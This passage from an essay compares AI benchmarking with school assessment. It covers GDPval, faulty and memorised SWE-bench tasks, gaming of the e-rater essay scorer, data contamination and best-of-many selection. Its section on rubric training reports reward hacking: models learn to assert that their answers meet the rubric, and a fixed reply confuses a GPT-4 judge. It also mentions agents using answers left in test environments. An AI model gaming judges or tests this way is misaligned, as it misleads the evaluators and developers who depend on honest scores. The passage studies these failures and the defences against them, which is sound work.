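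Disagreement matters less for a model's overall score, because it largely averages out over hundreds of comparisons. Vermont's statewide averages were fairly precise for the same reason, even though individual pupils' scores weren't.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original results. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. Both models are now more than a year old and well behind the best available, so these scores are useful mainly for understanding the test.

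GDPval also covers only part of each job. Each task's brief gives the model everything it needs to know, whereas professionals often have to find out what the client wants. Models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. The benchmark leaves out work that involves talking to other people or using a company's own software. A model that matched professionals on every GDPval task might still be unable to do any of the 44 jobs.

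### Complete paid projects

A longer task tests more of the job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on complete freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. In the first results, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out within weeks of each other, and both claimed to measure economically valuable work. GDPval put the best AI system close to professionals, while the Remote Labor Index put the best system close to zero. Task length could explain part of the difference. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a task with five necessary steps 59% of the time, but one with 20 steps only 12% of the time. The kinds of work also differ. These figures are too old to describe current agents, but the gap shows how much a claim about "real work" depends on which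 work the evaluators sampled.

### More tasks or more runs

AI evaluators can easily run a model on the same task many times, which is like giving a pupil the same task on different days. This lets them tell whether a low score came from an unsuitable task or an unlucky run. But repeated runs can't make up for having too few tasks.

GDPval ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks and had three experts judge every result, which gave nine comparisons per task. Suppose a model wins half of its comparisons overall, but nearly always wins on some tasks and nearly always loses on others. If the variance is 0.10 between tasks and 0.15 within a task, and the nine comparisons are independent, the standard error of the win rate is √((0.10 + 0.15/m)/n), where m is the number of comparisons per task and n is the number of tasks.

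| Tasks | Comparisons per task | Total comparisons | Standard error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9 | 45 | 15 |
| 5 | 90 | 450 | 14 |
| 220 | 9 | 1,980 | 2.3 |
| 220 | 90 | 19,800 | 2.1 |
| 440 | 9 | 3,960 | 1.6 |

The variances are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. Doubling the number of tasks improves precision much more than making ten times as many comparisons on the same tasks, which barely helps. The public set has only five tasks per occupation, so a model's win rate for a single occupation, such as accountants, would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Comparing two models on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, because tasks that are hard for both affect them equally.

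### What help the model gets

A harness can give one model more help than another, just as Vermont's teachers gave some pupils more help than others. The GDPval researchers ran Claude through Anthropic's own app to include its tools for creating files. They gave OpenAI's models web search, a tool for running code and some extra software. Each company's models could then work roughly as customers would use them, but the scores reflect whole products rather than the models alone.

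The researchers also tested a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and to look at its documents as images before submitting them. The prompt eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

As with ARC-AGI-3, whether to allow such help depends on what the score is meant to show. Evaluators should at least report the help alongside the score. Most Vermont teachers didn't require their pupils to report the help they received.

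### Auditing the tasks

Realistic tasks have more parts than exam questions, and the parts may not be consistent with each other. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which an agent writes and runs programs. Each task consists of instructions, a reference solution, a scoring program and the computer environment the agent works in. Task writers know how they solved the task, so they can easily forget to mention a choice that the solution depends on.

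The researchers built BenchGuard, which gives a language model all four parts and asks it to look for contradictions. They tried it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed. They found 12 defects, all of which the creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions named a different data file from the one that the reference solution used. In another, the instructions required a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the scoring program looked for the drugs' names, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

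Those 12 defects don't show how many others BenchGuard missed, because the audit itself found them. A second test gives a better indication, because experts had independently re-reviewed 50 tasks from the biology benchmark BIXBench and corrected 24 problems. Five language models together found 20 of them (83.3%), while the best single model found 13. The whole audit cost less than $15.

All five models also reported something the experts had missed, which was that one reference solution left out two samples that the instructions never mentioned. But the models produced 383 reports for the 50 tasks, including many duplicates and minor complaints, so people still have to decide which ones matter. In this case, reviewing all the reports that didn't match the experts' corrections took under an hour.

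Tasks are worth auditing again even after careful human review. Later checks found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that people had screened for faults.

Defects like the wrong file name make models look worse than they are, but other defects inflate their scores. A scoring program that checks too little will accept wrong answers. Agents also sometimes find answers left in the test environment by mistake, and a score obtained that way doesn't show whether the agent could have done the work. Checking only the final product may not reveal this, so evaluators also need to look at how the agent produced it, as an OSCE examiner does by watching the candidate.

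### When developers can practise on thousands of tasks

A trainee accountant might prepare a few dozen reports before qualifying, and would almost certainly learn some accountancy by doing so. A developer can pay professionals to write thousands of tasks like those in GDPval, have a model attempt each one many times and use an automated grader to decide which attempts to reinforce. Much of what the model learns will be useful outside the test. If the tasks cover enough of an occupation, practising for the test is practising the work, and the reformers' argument may hold better for models than it did for Vermont's pupils.

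Performance assessment is easier to game when judges reward something other than good work. Training a model on their preferences improves whatever they notice, and a badly laid-out slide is easier to notice than a wrong assumption buried in a spreadsheet. Automated graders also make mistakes. GDPval's automated grader disagreed with human experts about a third of the time, and a model trained against it for long enough would probably learn to exploit some of its mistakes.

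The argument also fails for the parts of a job that the tasks leave out. A model trained on self-contained documents may get no better at finding out what clients want or dealing with colleagues. Its score then overstates its progress on the whole job, as with the class that drilled two elements out of ten.

Koretz and colleagues warned in their first full report on Vermont that higher scores on a performance assessment don't prove that it is working, any more than they do on a multiple-choice test. They recommended additional measures of the same skills. For a benchmark like GDPval, one such measure would be tasks from occupations that the developer never names. OpenAI published tasks from all 44 of its occupations, so other companies know what kind of work to train their models on. If it had kept ten occupations entirely secret, their tasks could have served as audit items.

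## Hidden rubrics and hidden tests

Vermont's teachers knew how raters would score their pupils' portfolios because the state had given them the rubric, the written criteria for judging the work. An examiner can also keep the rubric secret, so that candidates know the task but not what will earn marks. Educators have long disagreed about which is better. AI evaluators face the same choice when they decide whether to let a model see the criteria or software tests that they will use to score its work.

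### Teaching to the rubric

Stecher and Mitchell (1995), in *Portfolio-Driven Reform*, surveyed and interviewed 20 fourth-grade teachers in Vermont about mathematical problem solving. Many teachers were unsure what problem solving involved, and the rubric was the most concrete guide they had. It covered all seven skills they mentioned most often. One teacher said, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." Teachers also said they turned down otherwise useful tasks that raters couldn't score on all seven criteria.

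The rubric at least gave teachers something definite to teach, which helped because 40% of them struggled to define problem solving when the researchers asked. But it also gave credit for extending a solution to a more complicated situation, which a couple of teachers thought was unnatural for children of that age. A pupil can learn to add a sentence that does this to every piece of work without getting better at mathematics. Koretz and Béguin treat teaching to the rubric as an opportunity for coaching, since the choice of rubric is often partly arbitrary.

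In *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress*, Torrance, Colley and colleagues (2005) found something similar among older students. They interviewed 237 learners and 95 people involved in assessing them, in British sixth forms, colleges, workplaces and adult education. Clearer criteria had helped more learners stay on their courses and gain qualifications. Tutors used the criteria to comment on successive drafts, choose evidence for portfolios and even ask leading questions while observing trainees at work. The researchers warned that "criteria compliance" could come to replace learning.

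Their evidence is stronger on qualifications than on learning. They relied on interviews, observations and questionnaires, and had no separate test of what the learners knew, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement was score inflation. Other research has found that explicit criteria can raise students' marks, reduce their anxiety and help them check their own work. But if teachers mark with the same rubric they gave to students, marks will go up whether students have learned the subject or just the rubric.

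Supporters of open criteria reply that secrecy is unfair. Some students can work out what examiners want because their parents went to university or their friends took the course last year. Students without those advantages also tend to be less willing to ask a tutor. A hidden rubric then partly measures how well candidates know what examiners want, which is unrelated to what the test is meant to measure.

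This seems right to me as far as it goes, but handing out a list of criteria doesn't solve the problem either.

 In one study, students couldn't see how sample essays met the criteria until their teachers showed them.

### Fooling an essay-scoring program

A secret rubric also stops being secret if people can find out what raises scores. This is easiest when software does the scoring, because it applies the same rules every time. ETS's e-rater program, which helps score GRE essays, measures features such as length, organisation, grammar and vocabulary. It combines them using weights that ETS chose so that the program's scores would match those human readers had given to earlier essays.

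*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) compares this to judging how well read people are by the books in their homes, which works only until people start buying books for show.

ETS looked for such weaknesses before it used e-rater on the GRE. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) summarises a contest whose results first came out in 2001. According to ETS, 27 people took part, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked and tried to write some essays that it would score too high and others too low. Two trained readers also scored each essay from 1 to 6, without knowing what the writer had intended.

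The writers made 30 attempts to get an inflated score, and 26 of them worked.

| How far e-rater's score exceeded the readers' average | Number of essays |
| --- | --- |
| 3 points or more | 3 |
| 2 to 3 points | 5 |
| 1 to 1.5 points | 12 |
| Half a point | 6 |
| Not at all | 4 |

Essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times produced some of the largest gaps between e-rater's scores and human readers' scores. NCTE's *Position Statement on Machine Scoring* (2013), from the main US association of English teachers, notes that some such essays got the top score of 6 from e-rater and very low scores from readers. Only 10 of the 24 attempts to get an unfairly low score from e-rater worked.

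The contest also shows why a good match with human scores isn't enough. On these essays, e-rater's scores correlated at only about 0.4 with each reader's, while the two readers' scores correlated at 0.82. In a later ETS study of ordinary GRE essays on a general issue, e-rater's correlation with a reader was about 0.8, slightly higher than the correlation between two readers. ETS had improved e-rater in the meantime, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But length and vocabulary can predict quality well when people are simply trying to write a good essay, and badly when they are trying to raise those two measures.

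In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates wrote a program that generated an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense from up to three keywords. They finished it in four weeks, meeting once a week, and based it largely on a published description of e-rater. One essay contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE. All scored between 4 and 6, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit of 1,000.

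ETS researchers later built a detector for the program's essays. Perelman replies that this solves the wrong problem, because students can't use the program in an exam room but can memorise long words and pad out paragraphs. He adds that the newer e-rater still gave a 5 to about 75% of one set of 20,000 nonsense essays, even though the detector could now flag them.

Real candidates seem to have benefited from this kind of preparation. E-rater scored GRE issue essays from mainland China up to 0.6 standard deviations higher than human readers did. ETS researchers suggested that this might be because coaching schools had students memorise long passages of well-formed text. A human reader may notice that such a passage doesn't quite fit the question, but e-rater mostly rewards its grammar and structure.

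Partly because of such differences between groups, ETS decided to use e-rater only to check human scores. If e-rater's score is within half a point of the first reader's, the candidate gets the reader's score. If not, a second person scores the essay and the candidate gets the average of the two human scores. E-rater's score never counts toward the result, so fooling it only gets the essay a second human reader. This saves less money than full automation would, since ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one reader.

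### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Hidden tests might work better for programming, where software can run the candidate's code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs from 12 open-source projects. A model gets the project's code from before the fix and a description of the bug, and writes a change to fix it. Software then runs tests that should pass only if the change fixes the bug, and other tests that check whether it broke anything else. The model doesn't see any of the tests, so it can't write code that does nothing but pass them.

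OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. Developers came to report scores on it routinely when they announced new models. Eighteen months after the release, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and recommended that other developers do the same.

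OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each one.

| Fault | Share of audited problems |
| --- | --- |
| Tests demand details of the solution that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

In one problem, the tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentioned that name, so a model that fixed the bug but called its function something else would fail. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

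The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Flaws in the benchmark could therefore have caused most of the best model's failures.

Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

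OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they remembered. GPT-5 had the solutions and up to 15 tries to get the models to reproduce them, and another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. The exercise shows that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how much this raised their scores.

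The tests were hidden from the model during the evaluation, but they and the solutions had been on the web for years. An unstated requirement then favours models that have seen the answer, just as an unstated essay criterion favours students who know someone who can tell them about it.

The tests could also be too lenient. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that the people who maintain these projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed. METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

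### Requirements that candidates can and can't infer

A criterion can stay hidden if a competent person with the same materials could work it out. For example, a programmer doesn't need to be told that a fix shouldn't break the rest of the program.

| Hidden check | Could a competent programmer infer it? |
| --- | --- |
| Existing features still work | Yes |
| The fix handles unusual inputs of the kind described | Yes |
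| New code follows the conventions of the code around it | Usually, by reading that code |
| A new function has one particular name | No, unless the project's conventions dictate it |
| The change also fixes two bugs that nobody mentioned | No |

The same distinction applies to essays. A history examiner can reasonably give marks for weighing conflicting evidence without telling students in advance, because good historians do that anyway. Giving marks for naming a particular historian would be unfair if the course never required students to read that historian.

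OpenAI used this distinction when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how AI agents examined each suspect task with access to the project's code, to distinguish ambiguity that nearby code resolves from requirements that nobody could infer. After a researcher reviewed the agents' findings, the count of broken tasks was 200 out of 731. Engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

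The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14% of the total. The engineers gave weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the most common problem in only 9.4% of tasks. The model must therefore have also passed tasks with other main faults, such as unstated requirements, making up at least about 5% of the total. Models may have guessed some of those requirements or remembered them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI itself warned of evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro when it announced GPT-5.5.

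According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has also dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its indices and replaced it with DeepSWE. DeepSWE's 113 problems come from private code, so a model is less likely to have seen the solutions. Human experts have checked the problems, which should catch some of the unfair requirements.

### Training a model on a rubric

Developers now use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. The model answers a question, and a second model, the judge, decides which criteria the answer meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward:

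R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each s is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight.

Suppose a medical rubric has five equally weighted criteria, each for mentioning a relevant point. A short answer that covers the three most important points scores 0.6. A rambling answer that covers all five, but buries an urgent warning among unsuitable advice, scores 1. Unsuitable advice lowers the score only if the rubric includes a criterion that penalizes it.

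*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies medical consultations. It reports that after training with a summed reward, coverage of relevant content rose by 5 points while the appropriateness of the answers fell by 28, to less than half its original level. Judges from two other model families compared answers without seeing any rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of cases and the other in nearly all.

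Training with a better judge doesn't eliminate gaming. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge, then used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare it with the original model.

| Did the judges have the rubric? | Model they preferred | Share of questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Trained | 85.8% |
| No | Original | 78.4% |

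The judges applied the rubric correctly, but it left out qualities such as precision, relevance and conciseness, which got worse. These comparisons depend on AI judges, which have their own biases, and a panel of doctors would provide better evidence. But the same judges reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, so the rubric must account for much of the difference.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that as the total score rose, scores fell even for some qualities the rubric included, because the model favoured those covered by more criteria. If seven criteria out of ten concern completeness and one concerns clarity, a model can raise its total score by sacrificing clarity to be more complete. Xia and colleagues suggest comparing answers on each quality separately, so that the number of criteria no longer decides how much each quality counts.

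Models can also exploit the judge's mistakes. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program could beat real models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard judged by GPT-4, by giving the same reply to every question. The reply imitated the layout of the judge's instructions to confuse GPT-4 about what it was comparing, and it achieved a win rate of 86.5% without answering any of the questions.

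The researchers had to design that reply themselves, but ordinary training now produces milder versions of the trick. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that learned to state that their answers were correct or met the rubric, which the judge could reward with high scores. At one stage of training, all eight of a model's answers got full marks on 41.2% of questions, so the scores no longer distinguished between them. Some of those answers may have deserved full marks.

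Defences have improved as well. *OPD Before RL* had a judge re-mark suspicious answers with instructions to ignore such claims. It also tried requiring the judge to quote supporting text, then checking the quotation. *Rubric Dropout* recommends marking the same answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably learning to please the training judge. The second judge should come from another family because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that scores from a judge in the training judge's own family fell less.

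### Publishing part of the rubric

A compromise is to publish what the test measures and some sample criteria, but withhold the exact scoring key until the test is over. The aim is to let candidates prepare for the subject without letting them prepare only for the marks. The two-agent chat exam at Illinois withheld its rubric from the interviewer for a different reason, to stop the interviewer from giving away answers.

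| Part of the scoring | When to publish it | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The construct | Before the test | Everyone knows which ability counts |
| Sample criteria with marked examples | Before the test | Newcomers can see what good work looks like |
| Names, formats and other details nobody could infer | With the task | Candidates don't need luck or inside knowledge |
| The full criteria, weights and test code | After the key is retired | Outsiders can check the scoring |

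The "get_annotation" problem could have specified the function's name without revealing the inputs that the tests used. The name would have given away almost nothing about how to fix the bug.

Keeping the key secret isn't enough if the same key stays in use. A practice website scored Perelman's essays, and anyone who can submit enough work can work out what raises the score. A model in training gets a score after every attempt, so it can learn to exploit a rubric it has never seen. Evaluators can slow this by limiting submissions and reporting only total scores.

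Examiners can also rotate the criteria. If an examiner picks ten criteria at random for each sitting from a pool of 20 equally weighted ones, someone who prepared only for last time's ten will find that, on average, five of them count this time. The title of *Rubric Dropout* suggests a similar approach to training, in which a model can't rely on every criterion counting every time. Rotation makes scores harder to compare, since one set may be stricter than another, but the examiner can measure the difference by marking a sample of work with both sets.

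The withheld criteria can also serve as an audit. If a model's score rises much more on the published criteria than on withheld criteria for the same construct, the difference is probably score inflation, unless the model really improved more on the skills the published criteria cover.

Audit criteria can avoid a problem with Koretz and Béguin's audit items, which lack a clean baseline if a state adds them late. An examiner who has kept the first year's essays can mark them again with new criteria to get a baseline, even after seeing what people have been coaching. AI evaluators can do this easily, because they can store every answer and have software mark it again. The method works only for qualities that candidates had a chance to show in the original task. An examiner can judge from an old essay whether its author used evidence well, but not how the author would have answered a different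 question.

No study described here directly compares partial disclosure with full openness or full secrecy, so the case for it rests on how the alternatives have failed. It also depends on evaluators publishing what they find. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard have an audit trail, including the hidden details that its tests require, the checks for leaks and a separate score on any cleaner subset of tasks. He points out that OpenAI published the results of its two audits but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, other developers can't easily recalculate their scores on the sound tasks alone.

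## How an AI model differs from a student taking a test

Exam boards can assume that candidates forget most of the questions they have seen, have limited time to practise, and can't have ten copies of themselves sit the exam and keep the best result. They can also assume that people who are good at one part of a subject are usually good at the rest, and that all candidates know they are taking an exam. Language models can break all of these assumptions, but some of the same features let evaluators use methods that exam boards can't use with students.

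### How much a model remembers

A testing body can reuse a question after a few years because hardly anyone who saw it will remember it. Whether a model retains a question depends on how often the question appeared in its training data, how large the model is, and how much other text it was trained on afterwards.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by training models from scratch. They scattered questions and answers from seven multiple-choice benchmarks through ordinary web text, repeating some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training text. The table shows the percentage of questions each model then answered correctly.

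| Model's parameters (adjustable values) | Never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 42 | 48 | 57 | 96 |
| 350 million | 45 | 56 | 70 | 96 |
| 774 million | 49 | 65 | 81 | 96 |
| 1.6 billion | 52 | 68 | 82 | 95 |

Including a question four times in the training text added 6 points to the smallest model's score and 16 to the largest's. The researchers estimated that even one exposure might add as much as 3 points for the 774-million-parameter model, although 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.003% of its training text. *Hubble* (2025), a similar experiment with larger models, found that a single copy of each question could raise accuracy on three benchmarks. Accuracy on questions left out of the training text improved little, and sometimes fell.

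Models also forget test questions they saw in training. Developers now usually train models for much longer than those in the table, which had read about 20 fragments of text per parameter. When Bordt and colleagues kept training their smallest model on new text for five times that amount, it lost its whole advantage on questions it had seen 144 times. A model with seven billion parameters gained 17 points on average from seeing questions four times, then lost 87% of the gain during the next 13% of its remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the forgetting, except that its model kept a statistically significant advantage on questions seen 144 times. The paper suggests that this advantage came from differences between the groups of questions.

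A benchmark leak may do no harm in the first weeks of a long training run but could matter a great deal near the end. Questions that appeared repeatedly throughout training had the strongest effect.

Picking a remembered multiple-choice option is easier than reciting a whole solution. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a benchmark that requires written answers. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference, but around 100 raised scores close to the maximum. Scores fell back to roughly zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the text without learning the mathematics. These models had at most 344 million parameters and couldn't solve competition problems to begin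 with. A stronger model might both memorise the solutions and learn something useful from them.

### Paraphrases and translations

Rewording a test exposes a model that memorised the original wording, but it may not expose one that trained on reworded questions. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) showed that training on paraphrased test questions could bring a model up to GPT-4's scores on three popular benchmarks. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) showed that training on benchmark questions in Arabic also improved all four tested models' scores on the English originals.

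Most developers keep their training data private, so it is hard to find out how common such material is. The Olmo 3 models are an exception. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training, and a 1% sample of the earlier text, for semantic duplicates. These are training examples that teach a model how to solve a test problem without sharing its wording.

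They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of their problems from the programming site CodeForces. The MBPP result isn't very surprising, because one of its exercises is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain programs that do that. But developers' usual filters, which mostly look for shared strings of text, missed nearly all the duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

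Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how a realistic number of duplicates affects scores. They trained three models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each question in one half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. This is roughly the rate they had estimated for MBPP in the Olmo data. The models scored 13 to 17 points higher on that half than the same models trained without the duplicates, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, which had no duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse during training.

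This is a problem for secret test sets, because an evaluator who publishes half of a benchmark and hides the other half would see both scores rise together and might conclude that nothing was wrong. GSM1k, which was written to match an existing arithmetic benchmark, has the same weakness. A different test of the same ability is more informative, as NAEP was for checking New York's state scores, and Spiesberger and colleagues recommend always reporting a score from one.

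Their own comparisons of this kind gave mixed results. Training on MuSR duplicates raised the model's MuSR score by about 20 points but didn't improve its score on a set of detective puzzles. The model was close to guessing on those puzzles, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement. Duplicates barely helped with logic puzzles. Duplicates of MBPP exercises also raised scores on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned some programming.

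Paraphrases can also mislead evaluators in the other direction. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases where a model failed a question as originally worded but got a paraphrase right. Memorisation can't explain that, so part of any gap between original and reworded questions may just be sensitivity to wording.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) estimates contamination by measuring how much a model's score drops when the questions are paraphrased, then subtracting the drop for a model it treats as clean. If a model scores 80% on the original questions and 74% on the paraphrases, while the clean model scores 50% and 48%, the estimated contamination is 4 points rather than 6. The paper also compared model rankings on the two sets of questions and found that contamination rarely changed the order. That makes sense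 if most developers train on similar web text, because contamination that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking. But inflated scores can still mislead someone who needs to know whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

### The Soofi S leak

A German research consortium released Soofi S, a model for German and English, in July 2026. People who examined its published training data soon found reworded questions from GPQA, a science benchmark on which the consortium had reported results. The Decoder covered the discovery in *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), and the consortium's revised technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), confirms it.

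The consortium had meant to include only paraphrased practice questions from the training sections of 25 benchmarks. But GPQA's only section is the test itself, which its hosting site labels "train" by default, and the consortium's software selected sections by label. An audit found that three other benchmarks had been included for the same reason, though the consortium hadn't reported scores on them.

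Nobody noticed the leak during training. In the stage that included the leaked material, the model's score on the hardest GPQA questions rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4. This looked normal because its scores also rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9 points on a set of science and mathematics questions.

No one can say how many of those 11 points were real, but a comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, offers a clue. The Decoder's original article reported that Soofi S led Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA, whereas its lead on the other science and mathematics questions was 1.1 points. Much of the GPQA lead therefore probably came from the leak, although the two models' training data differed in many other ways.

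The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for every model in its comparison. According to The Decoder, it now automatically checks its training data against all its test questions. The technical report describes this check as a search for overlapping strings of words. That kind of filter missed nearly all the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data, and it could easily have missed these questions too, since the consortium had paraphrased them and translated some into German. The other new safeguard, a list of approved sections for each dataset, addresses the cause and seems more likely to prevent a repeat.

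The outsiders could find the leak only because the consortium had published its data. A developer with private data could make the same mistake and keep the inflated score.

### Practising for the format

Schools have limited time for test preparation, but a developer can give a model more practice questions than a student could answer in a lifetime, without taking any from the test itself.

Developers can add question-and-answer exercises to a model's training text, or choose the mixture of data that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call methods like these "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't regard this as malpractice, but they argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

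They compared 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Models improve with more computation during training, so the researchers estimated how much better newer models did for the same amount of it:

score = r + b × max(0, log C − c) + d × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and b is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so d is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

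The researchers then trained all the models further on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and estimated d again. They also gave this practice only to older models to see whether it would create a similar lead.

| | MMLU (points) | GSM8K (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newer models' lead | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer models' lead after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
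| Lead of older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |

Practice could therefore account for all of the newer models' advantage. Results on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, suggest that much of the MMLU advantage came from the format. These benchmarks normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant lead on them. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. The questions hadn't changed, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

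The multiple-choice practice is like the few minutes young children need to get used to an answer sheet, but practice on 600,000 mathematics problems goes far beyond that. Some newer models may be better at arithmetic because their developers chose better training material, and giving every model the same practice would hide that improvement by letting the older models catch up.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, accept that a test given after equal preparation measures what they call a model's potential, whereas an ordinary test measures how well the model works as it is. Measuring potential would help someone choosing a model to adapt for a specialised task, but someone who wants to use a model right away would want the ordinary test.

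Preparing 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks made the benchmarks agree much more about which models were best. Before the preparation, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time on average, and afterwards about 88% (a rise in Kendall's tau from 0.52 to 0.76). Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The method needs permission to train the models and at least 1,000 practice questions for each benchmark. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets a similar effect without practice questions or other training data by using reinforcement learning at the time of the test. Developers of private models would still have to let evaluators adjust them.

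### Keeping the best of many attempts

Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model that are all equally good. Each gets a benchmark score with a standard error of 2 points, so some will score above their true level by chance and others below it. The developer releases the version with the highest score. On average, that score is about 3 points too high, and the excess disappears when someone tests the model on new questions.

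| Equally good versions tested | Average excess in the best score (points) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

These figures assume that the errors are independent. Versions of one model often get the same questions right, and luck they all share doesn't affect which one scores highest. The relevant standard error therefore covers only the luck that differs between versions, and could be well below 2 points. But a developer may try hundreds of versions while deciding on data and training methods.

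Students who resit an exam can get a higher score by luck, but an exam board can limit how often they resit. An AI developer can benefit from luck in the same way by testing several versions of a model, and an evaluator may never learn about the versions the developer discarded.

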